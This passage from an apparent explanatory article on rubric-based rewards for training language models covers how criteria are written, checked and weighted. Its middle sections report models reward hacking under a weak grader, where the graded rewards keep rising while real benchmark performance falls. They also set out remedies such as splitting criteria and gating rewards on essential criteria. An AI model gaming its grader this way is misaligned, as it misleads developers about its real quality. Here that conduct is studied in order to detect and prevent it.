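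One reply is that noticing a difference between two answers is easier than thinking of every criterion in advance. To test how much their method depends on a stronger model, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, to write the criteria and grade answers against them. Average performance still rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did both. The benchmarks used rubrics that people had written or checked, so the improvement wasn't just agreement between two copies of the same model.

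But comparing answers can't reveal something they all lack. If every answer about a painkiller omits the warning for people with kidney disease, comparing them won't show that the warning is missing. OnlineRubrics even prompts its language model not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Outside information can fill some of these gaps. In an early experiment by Shao and colleagues with fixed rubrics, average performance was 56.7 when the criteria drew on web searches and 55.6 when a model wrote them from memory. Developers can also test proposed criteria on pairs of answers where they already know which is better, and discard any criteria that favour the worse answer.

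### Gaming the new criteria

Each new criterion gives the model another target, and the grader may credit answers that don't meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. On medical questions with a weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

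The weak grader's rewards kept rising after the model had stopped improving. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A better grader therefore removes much of the problem, and clearer criteria should remove more. About 36% of the mistakes involved answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Developers could split such criteria into separate ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes a complementary approach from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out random criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training.

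Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a stronger grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In training with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The gap can't reveal a missing criterion because both measurements rely on the same rubric.

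### Keeping long rubrics from hiding what matters

Splitting criteria and adding new ones makes rubrics longer, and minor criteria can then together outweigh an essential one. If the developer adds ten criteria worth 1 point each to the limewater rubric, an answer that meets all ten but never mentions limewater scores 10 out of 19, while an answer that gives only the limewater test scores 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a cause of reward hacking.

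Long rubrics also make each criterion harder to learn from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses a judge that compares two answers on the whole rubric at once. With K equally weighted criteria, the signal about each one shrinks roughly as 1/K², so it is about 16 times weaker with 20 criteria than with five. To avoid this, the paper proposes judging one criterion at a time.

Another remedy is to make essential criteria conditions for any reward, so that points on other criteria can't make up for failing them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. If limewater is essential, the answer that omits it scores zero. But when every answer fails, they all score zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

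A rubric can also improve without gaining criteria. Tian and colleagues keep the number of criteria fixed, and *EvoRubric* (2026) penalises the model that writes the criteria if it writes too many or makes them too long. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the rubrics had roughly five criteria each, but these became more specific during training. The share that only named a quality fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, while the share that stated a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a problem about the area of a rectangle, for example, the later rubric gave the grader the equation that the answer should derive.
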